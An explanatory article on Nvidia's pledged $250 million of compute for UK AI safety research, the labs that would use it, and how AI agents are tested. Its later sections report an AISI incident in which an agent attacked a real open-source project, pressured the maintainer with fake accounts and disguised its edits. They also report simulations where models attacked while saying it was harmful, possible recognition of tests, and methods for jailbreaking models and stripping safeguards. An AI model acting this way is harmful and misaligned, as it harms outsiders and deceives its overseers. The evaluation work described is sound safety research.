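# Nvidia's 2026 pledge of $250 million in computing for AI safety research in Britain

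## What Nvidia pledged and what is not yet agreed

In October 2026 the American chip company Nvidia pledged to give British researchers computing time, rather than money, for work on the safety and security of AI agents. Nvidia valued the pledge at $250 million over five years. When it announced the pledge, it had not yet settled which companies would run the computers or on what terms.

Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally built to draw images on screens. Drawing images requires many small calculations that can run at the same time. Training and running an AI model takes the same kind of arithmetic in enormous quantities, so most AI developers now use GPUs, and Nvidia has become the world's most valuable company by selling them. "Compute" is the processing capacity used to train, run and test models. Many people in the field rent it from cloud providers, which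 own data centres and let customers use the machines over the internet. Providers usually charge for AI work by the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. An Nvidia Cloud Partner is a company that rents out computing built on Nvidia's chips under a partnership with Nvidia.

"Agentic safety" is Nvidia's phrase for research on keeping AI agents from causing harm, whether by accident or through misuse. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal (a window for typing commands) or a robot. A person can decide what to do with a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent may act on its mistake, for example by deleting files, before anyone can review it.

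AI safety had been in the news for months before the pledge. trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026), a report from the Austrian news agency APA, traces the public debate to a series of cyberattacks by AI agents. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) points to Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers that had both disclosed cases of agents going rogue or behaving in unwanted ways. Britain mattered to this debate because of its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI models and runs structured tests of what they can do and how they behave. According to Meese's *Nvidia donerer regnekraft til KI-forskning i Storbritannia* (2026), President Trump had earlier barred American AI companies from testing their models at AISI, and he lifted the ban in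 the week of the pledge.

### The terms

Nvidia announced the pledge in a press release headed *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million to Advance UK Agentic Safety and Security Research*. Targeted News Service, which redistributes press releases, lists it under 13 October with a dateline of Santa Clara, California. The press reported it on Wednesday 14 October. The time difference probably explains the gap, as the first British reports came out when it was still the small hours in California. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared at an event in London on the evening of the 14th. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026), in Imperial College London's student newspaper, gives the date as 15 October, which is a day or two late.

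*Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (Dina, 2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. Nvidia is to provide $50 million of compute a year for five years through UK-based Nvidia Cloud Partners, on machines in Britain. Researchers would log in to a cloud company's data centre and run experiments on Nvidia chips. Nvidia would settle with the cloud company on terms the two have yet to agree.

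"Based in the UK" could mean a British company or the British arm of a foreign one. When NVIDIA (2025) announced an earlier programme of data centres in Britain, it named CoreWeave, Microsoft and Nscale as partners, of which only Nscale is British. Companies like these are the obvious candidates to supply the pledged computing, but this is a guess based on who already has the machines.

Dina lists the scope of the research as secure agents, the security of open models and the mitigation of threats. An open (more exactly, open-weight) model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, so outsiders can run, study and alter it. They can also strip out its safeguards, which is why its security is a separate research problem. The work is to use two Nvidia products, the OpenShell runtime (the software layer inside which a program executes) and the Sentry reference design (a blueprint for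 others to build from). The eventual agreements would have to make clear whether researchers must use these products to get computing time or may simply choose to.

### What "valued at" means

Nvidia's release describes a compute donation "valued at $250 million", so the figure is the value placed on computing time rather than a sum of cash. With $50 million a year in cash, a university could hire researchers, buy its own machines, pay for access to a commercial model, or rent GPUs from the cheapest provider. It can't do any of these with donated computing time, which is useful to a laboratory that has staff and experiments but too few machines, and much less useful to one that is short of people.

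Someone also has to pick the price at which to count the gift. The arithmetic is simple:

value of the donation = number of GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

Suppose, with invented prices, that Nvidia values each GPU-hour at $5. Then $50 million a year comes to 10 million GPU-hours. If a researcher could rent the same GPUs elsewhere for $2.50 an hour, those hours would cost her $25 million. The headline figure would not be false, but it depends on which price list is used, and the donor has a large say in that choice.

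The donation's cost to Nvidia is separate from its $250 million valuation. Nvidia might pay its partners their full public rate, negotiate a bulk discount, or take the computing hours in exchange for chips or credit. Under most of these arrangements, it would spend less than $250 million, possibly a lot less. Dina likewise describes the donation as valued at that sum "rather than priced at it".

The phrase "valued at $250 million over five years" also leaves open how much computing researchers will get. If Nvidia provides $50 million of computing each year and rental prices fall, researchers will get more GPU hours each year. If it instead reserves a fixed block of GPUs at the outset and keeps valuing them at the opening price, the stated total will stay the same while the machines age.

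Some press coverage blurred these distinctions. Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026) calls the pledge an investment and mentions "funding" for the laboratories, although Nvidia would get no stake and the laboratories would get no cash. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) more accurately describes the pledge as capacity rather than grant payments, but it gives the $50 million a year as an average, which would allow Nvidia to provide less at first and more later. Huang's own statement, as reported by The News International, was firmer and said that Britain is to receive computing worth $50 million each year.

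### Who is to receive it

Most of the computing is to go to what Dina calls the wider UK safety community. An undisclosed share is for work involving three institutions: BOLD, short for the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab, which Oxford University leads; SOFAIR, the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab, which University College London (UCL) leads; and Imperial College London, whose part is safety engineering and robotics.

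If "most" has its ordinary meaning, more than half of the $50 million a year goes to the wider community. That leaves BOLD, SOFAIR and Imperial less than $25 million a year between them, and perhaps much less, even though the headlines mostly named the universities.

The wider community is the vaguest and largest part of the pledge. It could cover other universities, charities that test AI models, independent researchers and companies. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, welcomed the donation as help for "Britain's AI innovators". That phrase would include companies, but Narayan does not decide who gets the machines.

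News reports differ on whether AISI is a recipient. The summary line of the trend.at report says Nvidia is supporting the institute, but the text beneath it says only that Britain has a strong reputation for checking AI models and that AISI is well regarded. Meese and The News International also mention AISI to explain why Britain matters in this field, but do not list it as a recipient. Times of Oman, working from Nvidia's statement, does not include AISI in its account of who gets what. Most likely, an editor shortened "Britain, home of AISI" to "AISI" in the trend.at summary. The institute might still get computing time as a member of the wider community, but by these accounts Nvidia has not promised it any.

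### The five startup investments

At the London event, Huang also announced that Nvidia plans to invest in five startups: Boltz, Foresight, Hiverge, Prima Mente and Riverlane. Some reports confused these investments with the compute donation, but they are ordinary investments in which Nvidia takes a stake in return for money. Butcher (2026), in *Jensen’s Paris, London, Berlin tour is hoovering up useful startups... for Nvidia*, lists them separately from the donation and links them to the £2 billion that Nvidia committed to British startups in September 2025. The investments were still only planned at the time of the event, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia bets on five UK startups* (2026).

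None of the five companies works mainly on AI safety. Boltz builds AI models of biological molecules for drug discovery. Foresight sells software that predicts delays in large construction projects, including data centres. Hiverge, in Cambridge, is making an AI tool that improves algorithms. Prima Mente trains models on biological data to study Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and related diseases. It already has time allocated on Isambard, a supercomputer in Bristol, according to NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*. Riverlane works on error correction for quantum computers.

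It is unclear whether Boltz was British when Nvidia introduced it as a London company. Butcher objected that every funding database, and Boltz's own launch coverage, placed it in Boston, where its founders had spun it out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Tech.eu's *London-based Boltz raises $110M Series A* (2026) places it in London by November, so the company may have moved. The $110 million is the whole funding round and does not show how large Nvidia's stake is.

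Money for these companies buys no computing time for safety researchers, so it should not be counted as part of the $250 million pledge or added to it.

### What was still open

Nvidia said the providers, technical architecture and commercial terms were still to be agreed when it announced the pledge. Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026) noted that day that the division of the computing among the recipients had not been disclosed either. Each of these could change what the pledge is worth to a researcher.

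- Providers. Nvidia had not named the cloud companies. The choice decides whose staff run the machines, how soon there is room on them, and whether researchers deal with one supplier or several.
- Technical architecture. This means which generation of GPU, how many of them in one place, and what network and storage connect them. A thousand GPUs on a fast shared network can train one large model together. The same thousand in small groups across several sites can't easily do that, though they may serve perfectly well for running many separate tests.
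- Commercial terms. Contracts for cloud computing normally fix the price per GPU-hour, whether the customer has reserved machines or must wait for idle ones, and what happens to hours that nobody uses. That last item matters more than it may seem to. Research comes in bursts, and if unused hours lapse at the end of each month, a donation worth $50 million on paper could deliver a good deal less.
- The split. Beyond the words "most" and "a proportion", Nvidia had given no figures. The wider community also needs some procedure for applying, and someone to judge the applications. If Nvidia does the judging, it will be choosing which safety research gets done on its machines. If a university consortium or a public funding body does it, Nvidia's part is closer to that of a supplier.

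Companies often settle details like these after an announcement of this size. Dina reports that none of the $250 million was under contract on 14 October, so the pledge was still a statement of intent. When Carrillo reported on the donation for Imperial's students on 22 October, the college had given no details of the projects or departments that would use the computing.

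## The laboratories and programmes that would use the computing

BOLD and SOFAIR were less than four months old when Nvidia named them as recipients. The British government had announced both in June 2026 as laboratories for fundamental AI research, which covers how AI systems learn and how to design them. Neither started as a safety laboratory, although the donation is meant for safety research.

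### The June 2026 award

The government is offering the two laboratories up to £60 million over six years through the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes much of the state's research money. In *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper, more reliable*, ministers say the laboratories are meant to make AI cheaper to run, more dependable and easier for businesses and public services to adopt. UKRI also wants Britain to depend less on large technology providers and remote data centres.

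UKRI first planned to fund a single laboratory with £40 million, but later chose to fund two with £60 million, or about £30 million each. Ntumba gives the same figure for BOLD in *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*. Each laboratory was to get about £8 million at first, and UKRI would release the rest only after an assessment in autumn 2026. Up to £44 million was therefore unconfirmed in June, and the assessment was due at about the time Nvidia made its pledge.

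The laboratories won the money through bids. David Barber, who leads SOFAIR, told Niven in *David Barber to lead national research lab to make AI more accessible* that experience from an earlier project, the Generative AI Hub, had greatly strengthened his bid. An EPSRC director called BOLD's proposal a "once-in-a-decade opportunity". UKRI's announcement gives no criteria or scores, so an outsider can't tell whether safety influenced the choice.

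With the award, the UK government also promised access to large-scale computing "worth tens of millions of pounds", but it did not name a machine. The most likely candidate is Bristol's Isambard-AI, a public machine. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Unveils New UK Partnerships at London Tech Week* reports that Nvidia supplied about 5,000 chips for it. Nvidia's donation would add to the computing that the two laboratories already expect from the state.

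### BOLD and open-ended learning

Jakob Foerster, an associate professor of engineering science at Oxford, leads BOLD, which combines five research groups at Oxford, UCL and Imperial into one laboratory. Its other senior members include Shimon Whiteson and Ani Calinescu at Oxford, Tim Rocktäschel and Laura Toni at UCL, and Antoine Cully at Imperial. Oxford expects the laboratory to hire 12 fellows and 18 doctoral students in its first phase.

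In one of its three lines of research, BOLD is looking for alternatives to backpropagation, the standard way of training a neural network. The computer measures the error in the network's output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how much each parameter contributed to the error. It then adjusts every parameter slightly. It has to keep each layer's intermediate results in memory until it works back to that layer, which is one reason training needs such expensive machines. BOLD hopes to find methods that use less memory, energy and computing. The other two lines are AI that works alongside people, such as a "co-scientist" that suggests hypotheses, and robots that learn from limited data using small onboard computers.

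The "open-ended learning" in BOLD's name is a broader idea, in which a system keeps producing new problems or solutions for itself. Normally people choose the data or the tasks, and training stops when the model no longer improves. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) defines open-endedness as the ability to generate "novel and diverse artifacts or solutions" continuously and autonomously. Rocktäschel had already argued for research in this direction in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022), which described a shift from learning from data to "learning what data to learn from".

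*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, a 2021 paper by Foerster, Rocktäschel and others that appears in the research index Ecosyste.ms, shows how this can work. A program generates random practice levels, such as mazes, and an agent attempts them. The program then estimates the agent's regret on each level:

regret = best score any agent could get on the level − score this agent got

Regret is almost zero on a maze that the agent already solves, and also on a maze with no way out, since no agent could do better there. It is high on mazes that a better agent would solve and this one doesn't, so the program stores those and has the agent practise on them. As the agent improves, the regret on its old mazes falls and harder ones replace them. The best possible score is usually unknown, so in practice the program has to approximate it. The researchers found that agents coped better with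 unfamiliar mazes when they learned only from the stored ones.

BOLD is too new to have published much, so its members' earlier papers are a better guide to its work. It has promised to release its training software, model weights, benchmarks and evaluation data.

The laboratory has also sought money and computing beyond the government grant. The University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches* lists Nvidia, its rival AMD and the cloud company Nscale among the collaborators. The firms Iconic and Lendable are paying for doctoral students. Nvidia had already given the groups behind BOLD academic grants, computing and engineering help. The university writes that AMD "will provide" computing, but the AMD executive it quotes speaks only of "exploring" this under a memorandum of understanding.

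### SOFAIR and open architectures

Barber's laboratory at UCL works with the universities of Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh. It studies architectures, the plans that fix which calculations a model performs and in what order. Nearly all leading language models use some version of the transformer, a design from 2017. In its basic form, a transformer compares every piece of a text with every other piece, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. According to the University of Edinburgh, SOFAIR aims to move beyond the few dominant architectures, which require immense computing resources. SOFAIR's researchers want designs that can run on widely available hardware, perhaps including home computers.

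They also intend to publish what they build. Their most concrete project is an open-source multimodal model, which handles more than one kind of material, such as text and images. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers join landmark UK Initiative to build next-generation open-source AI*, it will serve as an in-house testbed. The researchers can replace one component of their own model, retrain it and see what changed. Outsiders can rarely do this with a commercial model because they lack its training data and code.

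SOFAIR's members also want models to reason more robustly, recognise their own uncertainty and explain their answers. One of them, the Oxford computer scientist Yarin Gal, has done well-known work on uncertainty. With Sebastian Farquhar and others, he published *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* in 2024. Their method puts the same question to a model several times and groups the answers by meaning. It then calculates how widely the answers scatter:

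H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers with the i-th meaning. H is zero if ten answers all mean the same thing and about 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and it rises further as the answers spread across more meanings. A high value is a sign that the model may be making things up. The method misses errors that a model makes consistently, and it multiplies the computing needed for each question.

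This kind of work is fairly directly relevant to safety, since an agent that can detect its own uncertainty could stop and ask a person before it acts. The architectural work is less directly relevant.

### Imperial's safety engineering and robotics

Imperial appears in the pledge twice, as a member of BOLD and on its own. Cully, who leads its part in BOLD, is a professor of machine learning and robotics. He became known for *Robots that can adapt like animals*, a 2015 paper with Jeff Clune and others about a six-legged robot that learns to walk again after damage. Before the robot set out, a computer simulated a great many gaits and kept the best of each type. When the researchers broke one of its legs, the robot tried a few promising gaits from this collection and took under two minutes to find one that worked.

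Safety engineering is an older discipline, rooted in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Engineers list the ways a system could cause harm, estimate how likely each one is, and design the system so that a single failure does not lead to an accident. For a robot that runs on an AI model, this might mean a separate controller that limits the robot's speed near people, whatever the model commands. The approach is attractive because it does not require a full understanding of the model, which nobody has yet.

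Nvidia did not name the people at Imperial College London who would do this work. BOLD's grant supports Cully's robotics. Another possible user is the Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab, which is in the same department as Cully and studies safety among other subjects, but this is only a guess based on its field of work.

### The AI Security Institute

AISI is the best-known British organisation in this field, although Nvidia has not promised it any of the computing. The News International calls it one of the first state-backed bodies in the world to assess AI. The government created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, when it also put more weight on crime, cyberattacks and weapons. It tests models, studies how to make them safer and advises ministers. It began with no legal power to demand models from developers, so its access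 has depended on agreements with them. Carrillo reports that it recently confirmed it would work with developers including OpenAI to test new models before release.

AISI's staff can examine unreleased commercial models, whereas university researchers mostly work with open-weight models or products already on sale. AISI has been able to use Isambard-AI for its own computing.

The simplest way for outside researchers to work with AISI is to use Inspect, its free software for writing and running evaluations. A university group can write a test in Inspect and publish it, and AISI's staff can then run it on models the group will never have access to. Researchers can also apply for grants. In 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control, and Amazon's cloud division offered computing to go with it.

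The Alignment Project is a useful precedent for sharing out computing among the "wider UK safety community", which is to get most of Nvidia's computing. AISI, a public body, ran a competition for applicants, although a company supplied some of the computing. Nvidia could use the same arrangement, which would give AISI a large role in the pledge even if it received none of the computing itself.

### Matching the groups to the research themes

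Nvidia has announced three themes: secure agents, the security of open models, and threat mitigation. Radar Digital reports that the threat mitigation work would involve tests in controlled environments, and that the researchers are to develop evaluations that others can reproduce. Nvidia has not assigned the themes to particular groups, so any match has to be inferred from each group's existing work.

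SOFAIR is best suited to research on the security of open models. Its researchers will control the whole training process of their own model, so they could test whether safeguards built in during training survive when someone later alters the weights. BOLD also plans to release weights, so it has the same reason to care about the problem. But building an open model and securing it take different skills, and SOFAIR's founding announcements focus on building one.

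BOLD is the natural choice for part of the work on secure agents, because its members have spent years training agents and generating situations in which agents fail. Imperial could work on agents with physical bodies, whose mistakes can injure people. Neither has AISI's access to unreleased commercial agents, which companies are about to put into wide use.

The strongest candidates for threat mitigation are outside the three named projects. EconoTimes describes this theme as finding ways to defend against threats in real-world settings. That work calls for people who know how attackers behave, and AISI has them. Oxford also leads a separate Laboratory for AI Safety Research, which the university lists among its existing strengths, not as part of BOLD. Nvidia's decision to give most of the computing to the wider community looks sensible if groups like these receive some of it.

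### Safety research and capability research

Capability research enables AI systems to do more, or to do the same things more efficiently, while safety research makes them less likely to cause harm. Most of what BOLD and SOFAIR set out to do in June is capability research by these definitions. Neither the government's press release about the award nor UKRI's contains the word "safety". At BOLD's launch festival soon afterwards, the Nvidia executive John Josephakis looked forward to supporting "open models" and "more efficient ways to build AI". In October Nvidia named BOLD as a recipient of computing for safety research.

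The laboratories' public statements offer a partial answer to this. Foerster says that BOLD is looking for AI that is "better aligned with human needs" as well as more efficient, and the laboratory plans to keep people involved in what its systems do. Mirella Lapata, who works on SOFAIR at Edinburgh, hopes for more reliable and transparent systems. On this view, today's designs are a cause of the safety problem and better designs are the remedy, because a model that cannot detect when its output is a guess will be dangerous as an agent however many safeguards surround it. Both laboratories also publish their work, so outsiders can check it for faults.

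This has some merit, but it would let almost any improvement count as safety research, because a more capable model also makes fewer mistakes.

Sceptics can also point to the risks of open-ended learning, in which a system keeps generating its own goals and solutions. Sheth and colleagues argue that such a system is hard to predict and hard to keep aligned with what people want. Testing it may reveal little about what it will do after another month of learning. Their *Position* (2026) goes further, arguing that safety must come before the deployment of open-ended agents. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *What If AI Never Stops Learning?* summarises the research the group wants, including evaluations of risks that emerge over long periods and ways to monitor whether a system stays aligned as it changes.

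This is a criticism of neglect more than of open-ended research itself. BOLD would be a very good place for the work Sheth and colleagues ask for, since it will have open-ended systems to study. Whether it does that work depends on how its researchers divide their time and computing power.

The same methods often serve both safety and capability work. *Rainbow Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Mikayel Samvelyan and others including Foerster and Rocktäschel, describes an automatic search for prompts that get a language model to produce unsafe answers. The search keeps the most effective prompt for each combination of risk and style of attack, then alters these prompts to find stronger ones. More than 90% of the resulting attacks succeeded against the models tested, and further training on the attacks made a model safer. The underlying search method, MAP-Elites, also gave Cully's robot its collection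 of gaits. A grant officer would have needed to know the intended use of research on MAP-Elites to classify it as safety or capability work.

Sorting individual projects is more practical. One reasonable test is whether a result would still be useful if models never became more capable. Work on detecting made-up answers, finding attacks on an open model or designing a speed limiter for a robot easily passes. An alternative to backpropagation does not, since its main benefit is cheaper training. Research on how people and AI work together may or may not pass.

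Even such a strict rule would have a limited effect on what the laboratories do overall. If BOLD had planned to use 30% of its public computing for safety experiments, it could move those experiments onto Nvidia's machines, which are reserved for safety, and use the freed public computing for capability research without breaking the rule. Universities and funders know this problem well from grants, where a donation for one purpose often frees funds for another. To find out whether the pledge increases safety research, Nvidia or UKRI would have to ask each laboratory how much computing it uses for safety across all its machines, before and after the donation. Foerster and Barber could publish the pre-donation figure now.

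## How AI agents are tested and why it takes so much computing

Researchers can test a chatbot by giving it a list of questions and marking the answers. Testing an agent requires a task, tools and an environment to use them in, and a single attempt may take hundreds of steps. The same agent may behave well on one attempt and badly on the next, because a language model picks each word partly by chance. Researchers therefore run each test many times, and this repetition uses most of the computing. AISI published an unusually detailed account of this kind of work in 2026, after one of its tests went wrong.

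### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* traces the traffic to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model. AISI had set the agent a capture-the-flag challenge, in which it had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network, or "cyber range". The agent had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker corrupts software that the eventual victim relies on. Its target was a real open-source project on GitHub, the website where many programmers keep their code.

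The agent submitted malicious code to the project, then created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had run the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Mythos 5, out of its 43 runs. The other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5's rate of about one in five is a poor guide to ordinary use, because AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to test the limits of what the models could do. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs a faulty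 prompt also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution, although agents misbehaved in other runs with correct instructions. The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its work around the start of October, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

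### One evaluation, step by step

AISI's researchers built a new evaluation to find out whether other models would do the same (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The evaluation is a good example of how researchers generally test agents.

1. Define the harmful behaviour. "Attacks outsiders" is too loose to count, so the researchers divided a supply-chain attack into five stages. The first is looking into an outside target, which does no harm in itself. The last is trying to deliver malicious code to it.
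2. Build a simulated task. An automated pipeline wrote 100 scenarios, each a cybersecurity challenge with a stated target that the agent may attack. Every scenario opens with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Real agents often work from such summaries, because a model can only hold a limited amount of text and software has to condense the older part.
3. Give the agent tools. The agent issues commands and receives results, but no command is ever carried out. A second language model, Claude Opus 5, invents a realistic result for each one, using an auditing program called Petri. Nothing the agent does can reach the internet.
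4. Run it many times. AISI ran each scenario between two and five times per model, with a budget of 200 turns per run. For eight models this came to 3,100 runs.
5. Score the records. Few institutions have the staff to read 3,100 transcripts of this length, so Opus 5 classified them too.
6. Vary the conditions and repeat. The researchers change one thing, such as what the agent knows about its target, and run the test again to see whether the behaviour changes.

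The scoring deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. If a grading model wrongly flags one harmless run in 200, and the real behaviour occurs once in 1,000 runs, there will be about five false alarms for every true case, and people will have to check them all. Another weakness of AISI's arrangement is that Opus 5 simulated the environment and graded the results while also being one of the eight models under test.

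Testers also need to check old records. After the incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 past transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### What the simulations found

The table gives the share of runs in which each model reached the last stage and tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

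| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Models from more than one company showed this behaviour. AISI had already run this kind of test on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported a higher rate of it than in OpenAI's previous models.

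Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, at the bottom of the table, both have attack rates of zero, but their written reasoning differed. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited the attack's harmfulness or the limits of the task, while GPT-5.5's mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often where attacking is easier, which a table of rates can't show.

The researchers also replayed the July incident from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They edited the agent's summary of its work so far, adding as many as 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue for 50 simulated turns, 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification. Separately, they asked the model directly whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would hurt anyone.

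With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every run, even with all 16. The number of runs with attacks fell, to three out of 25, only after the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

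This is the best argument for tests that use a lot of computing over tests that use little. Asking a model a question takes seconds of computing, but a safety case built on Mythos 5's answers would have been badly wrong. Testers could learn what it did fifty turns into a difficult task only by running all fifty turns.

Mythos 5 often justified the attack by stating that the maintainer was simulated, but its reasons for saying so were poor. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project in 90% of its answers, although plenty of human programmers keep one. In 12% it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although that was the actual year. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured finishing the task, but they had no access to the training process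 and say that their evidence is indirect.

The low rates for Anthropic's newer models are harder to interpret. Mentions of a possible alignment test, meaning a test of whether a model acts as intended, appeared in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs but much more often in the newer models' runs. The newer models may have behaved better because of better training, or because they recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this. AISI holds that its data cannot separate the two explanations, which seems right. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have attacked more freely than it would on the real internet, because its reasoning in 89% of runs included the statement that its tool results were made up.

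### Why rare behaviour is expensive to find

A behaviour that appears in one run in a thousand may matter more than one that appears in 60% of runs. The common behaviour is easy to find, but developers would probably release the model without noticing the rare one, and customers might then run the model millions of times a day.

Let p be the probability that the behaviour occurs in one run. If the runs are independent, the probability of seeing it in none of n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a researcher needs

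(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The 3 comes from ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Testing for a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs therefore takes about 3,000 runs, roughly as many as AISI used for all eight models together.

By the same rule, if n runs turn up no cases, the researcher can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. Opus 5.5 had no cases in 300 runs, which rules out a rate above about 1%, and GPT-5.5 had none in 500, which rules out a rate above 0.6%. Neither result is close to ruling out a rate of one in 1,000. Mythos 5.1 had one case in 300 runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one in 12,000 and one in 54.

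Even these limits are a bit generous, because AISI ran the same 100 scenarios several times each. A model that misbehaves only in some unusual situation will never do so in testing if none of the 100 scenarios contains that situation. Writing new scenarios helps with this problem in a way that repeating the old ones doesn't.

Testing whether a fix works takes far more runs than finding the problem. Suppose a developer retrains a model, hoping to halve the rate of a behaviour that occurs in one run in 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 47,000 runs of each version.

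Capability tests need fewer attempts, because one success is enough to show that a model can do something. AISI gave a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview only ten attempts at each of two cyber ranges, and ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that the model solved one six times and the other three times. Ten attempts are too few to measure its success rate precisely, but they showed that it could solve both. However, capability tests become obsolete as models improve. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by December 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range AISI had built.

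Researchers can find a rare failure in far fewer runs by searching for the situations most likely to trigger it, as in the automated search for harmful prompts that several of BOLD's members helped to develop. After testing whether coding agents would sabotage their work, AISI named this kind of search as an important next step (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). It also warned that its tests might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success. A search can't show how often a failure would happen in normal use, so researchers who need the rate still have to run the test many times.

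### From runs to GPU-hours

Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces that average somewhat less than a word in English. AISI's runs had a ceiling of one million tokens each. Opus 4.8, which reasoned at unusual length, hit the ceiling in 153 of its 200 runs, while most of the other models never did. At the ceiling, 3,000 runs come to 3 billion tokens. The conversion to computing time is then

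GPU-hours = tokens ÷ (tokens per second per GPU × 3,600)

The speed is the least certain part of this estimate, because it depends on the size of the model, the type of chip and how many runs can share a GPU. For illustration, the 3,000 runs would need about 830 GPU-hours at a fast 1,000 tokens per second and about 8,300 at a slow 100.

Long agent runs tend to be slow because the model has to take account of everything earlier in the run for each new token. Storing intermediate results avoids recomputing them but takes up GPU memory, so the GPU can handle fewer runs at once. The model that simulates the environment and the one that grades the transcripts also need computing. If each handled as many tokens as the agent, the total would triple.

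A well-equipped university group can get a few thousand GPU-hours, but researchers need more when they want the same precision across many conditions. AISI's replay of the July incident covered ten models at nine levels of clarification, with 25 runs for each combination. At 3,000 runs per combination, the replay would take 270,000 runs and, on the same assumptions, between 75,000 and 750,000 GPU-hours for the agents alone.

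Donated GPUs would not give a university any extra runs of Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra, because those models run on computers that their developers control. The university could use the GPUs to run open-weight models as agents, simulators and graders, so the pledge is most useful for research on open-weight models.

### Testing open-weight models

Only the developer can change a closed model's safeguards, so testers can treat them as fixed. But they have to test how an open-weight model behaves both as released and after someone has tried to train its safeguards away.

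Researchers measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests, retrain a copy on material chosen to weaken those refusals, and measure again. They repeat this with different material and different amounts of training. They also check that the retrained copy is still competent, because a model that has lost most of its abilities along with its safeguards is less of a threat. The result is a curve showing how much retraining the safeguards survive.

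*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, including Yarin Gal of SOFAIR and researchers from AISI, tried to prevent models from learning dangerous material in the first place. The team removed text on potentially dangerous biology from the training data and trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Most safeguards instead teach a finished model to refuse. The team then retrained the models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of material they had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with existing safeguards added after training. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information that it was given in the prompt or could look up, which is a serious limitation for agents because they often have a search tool.

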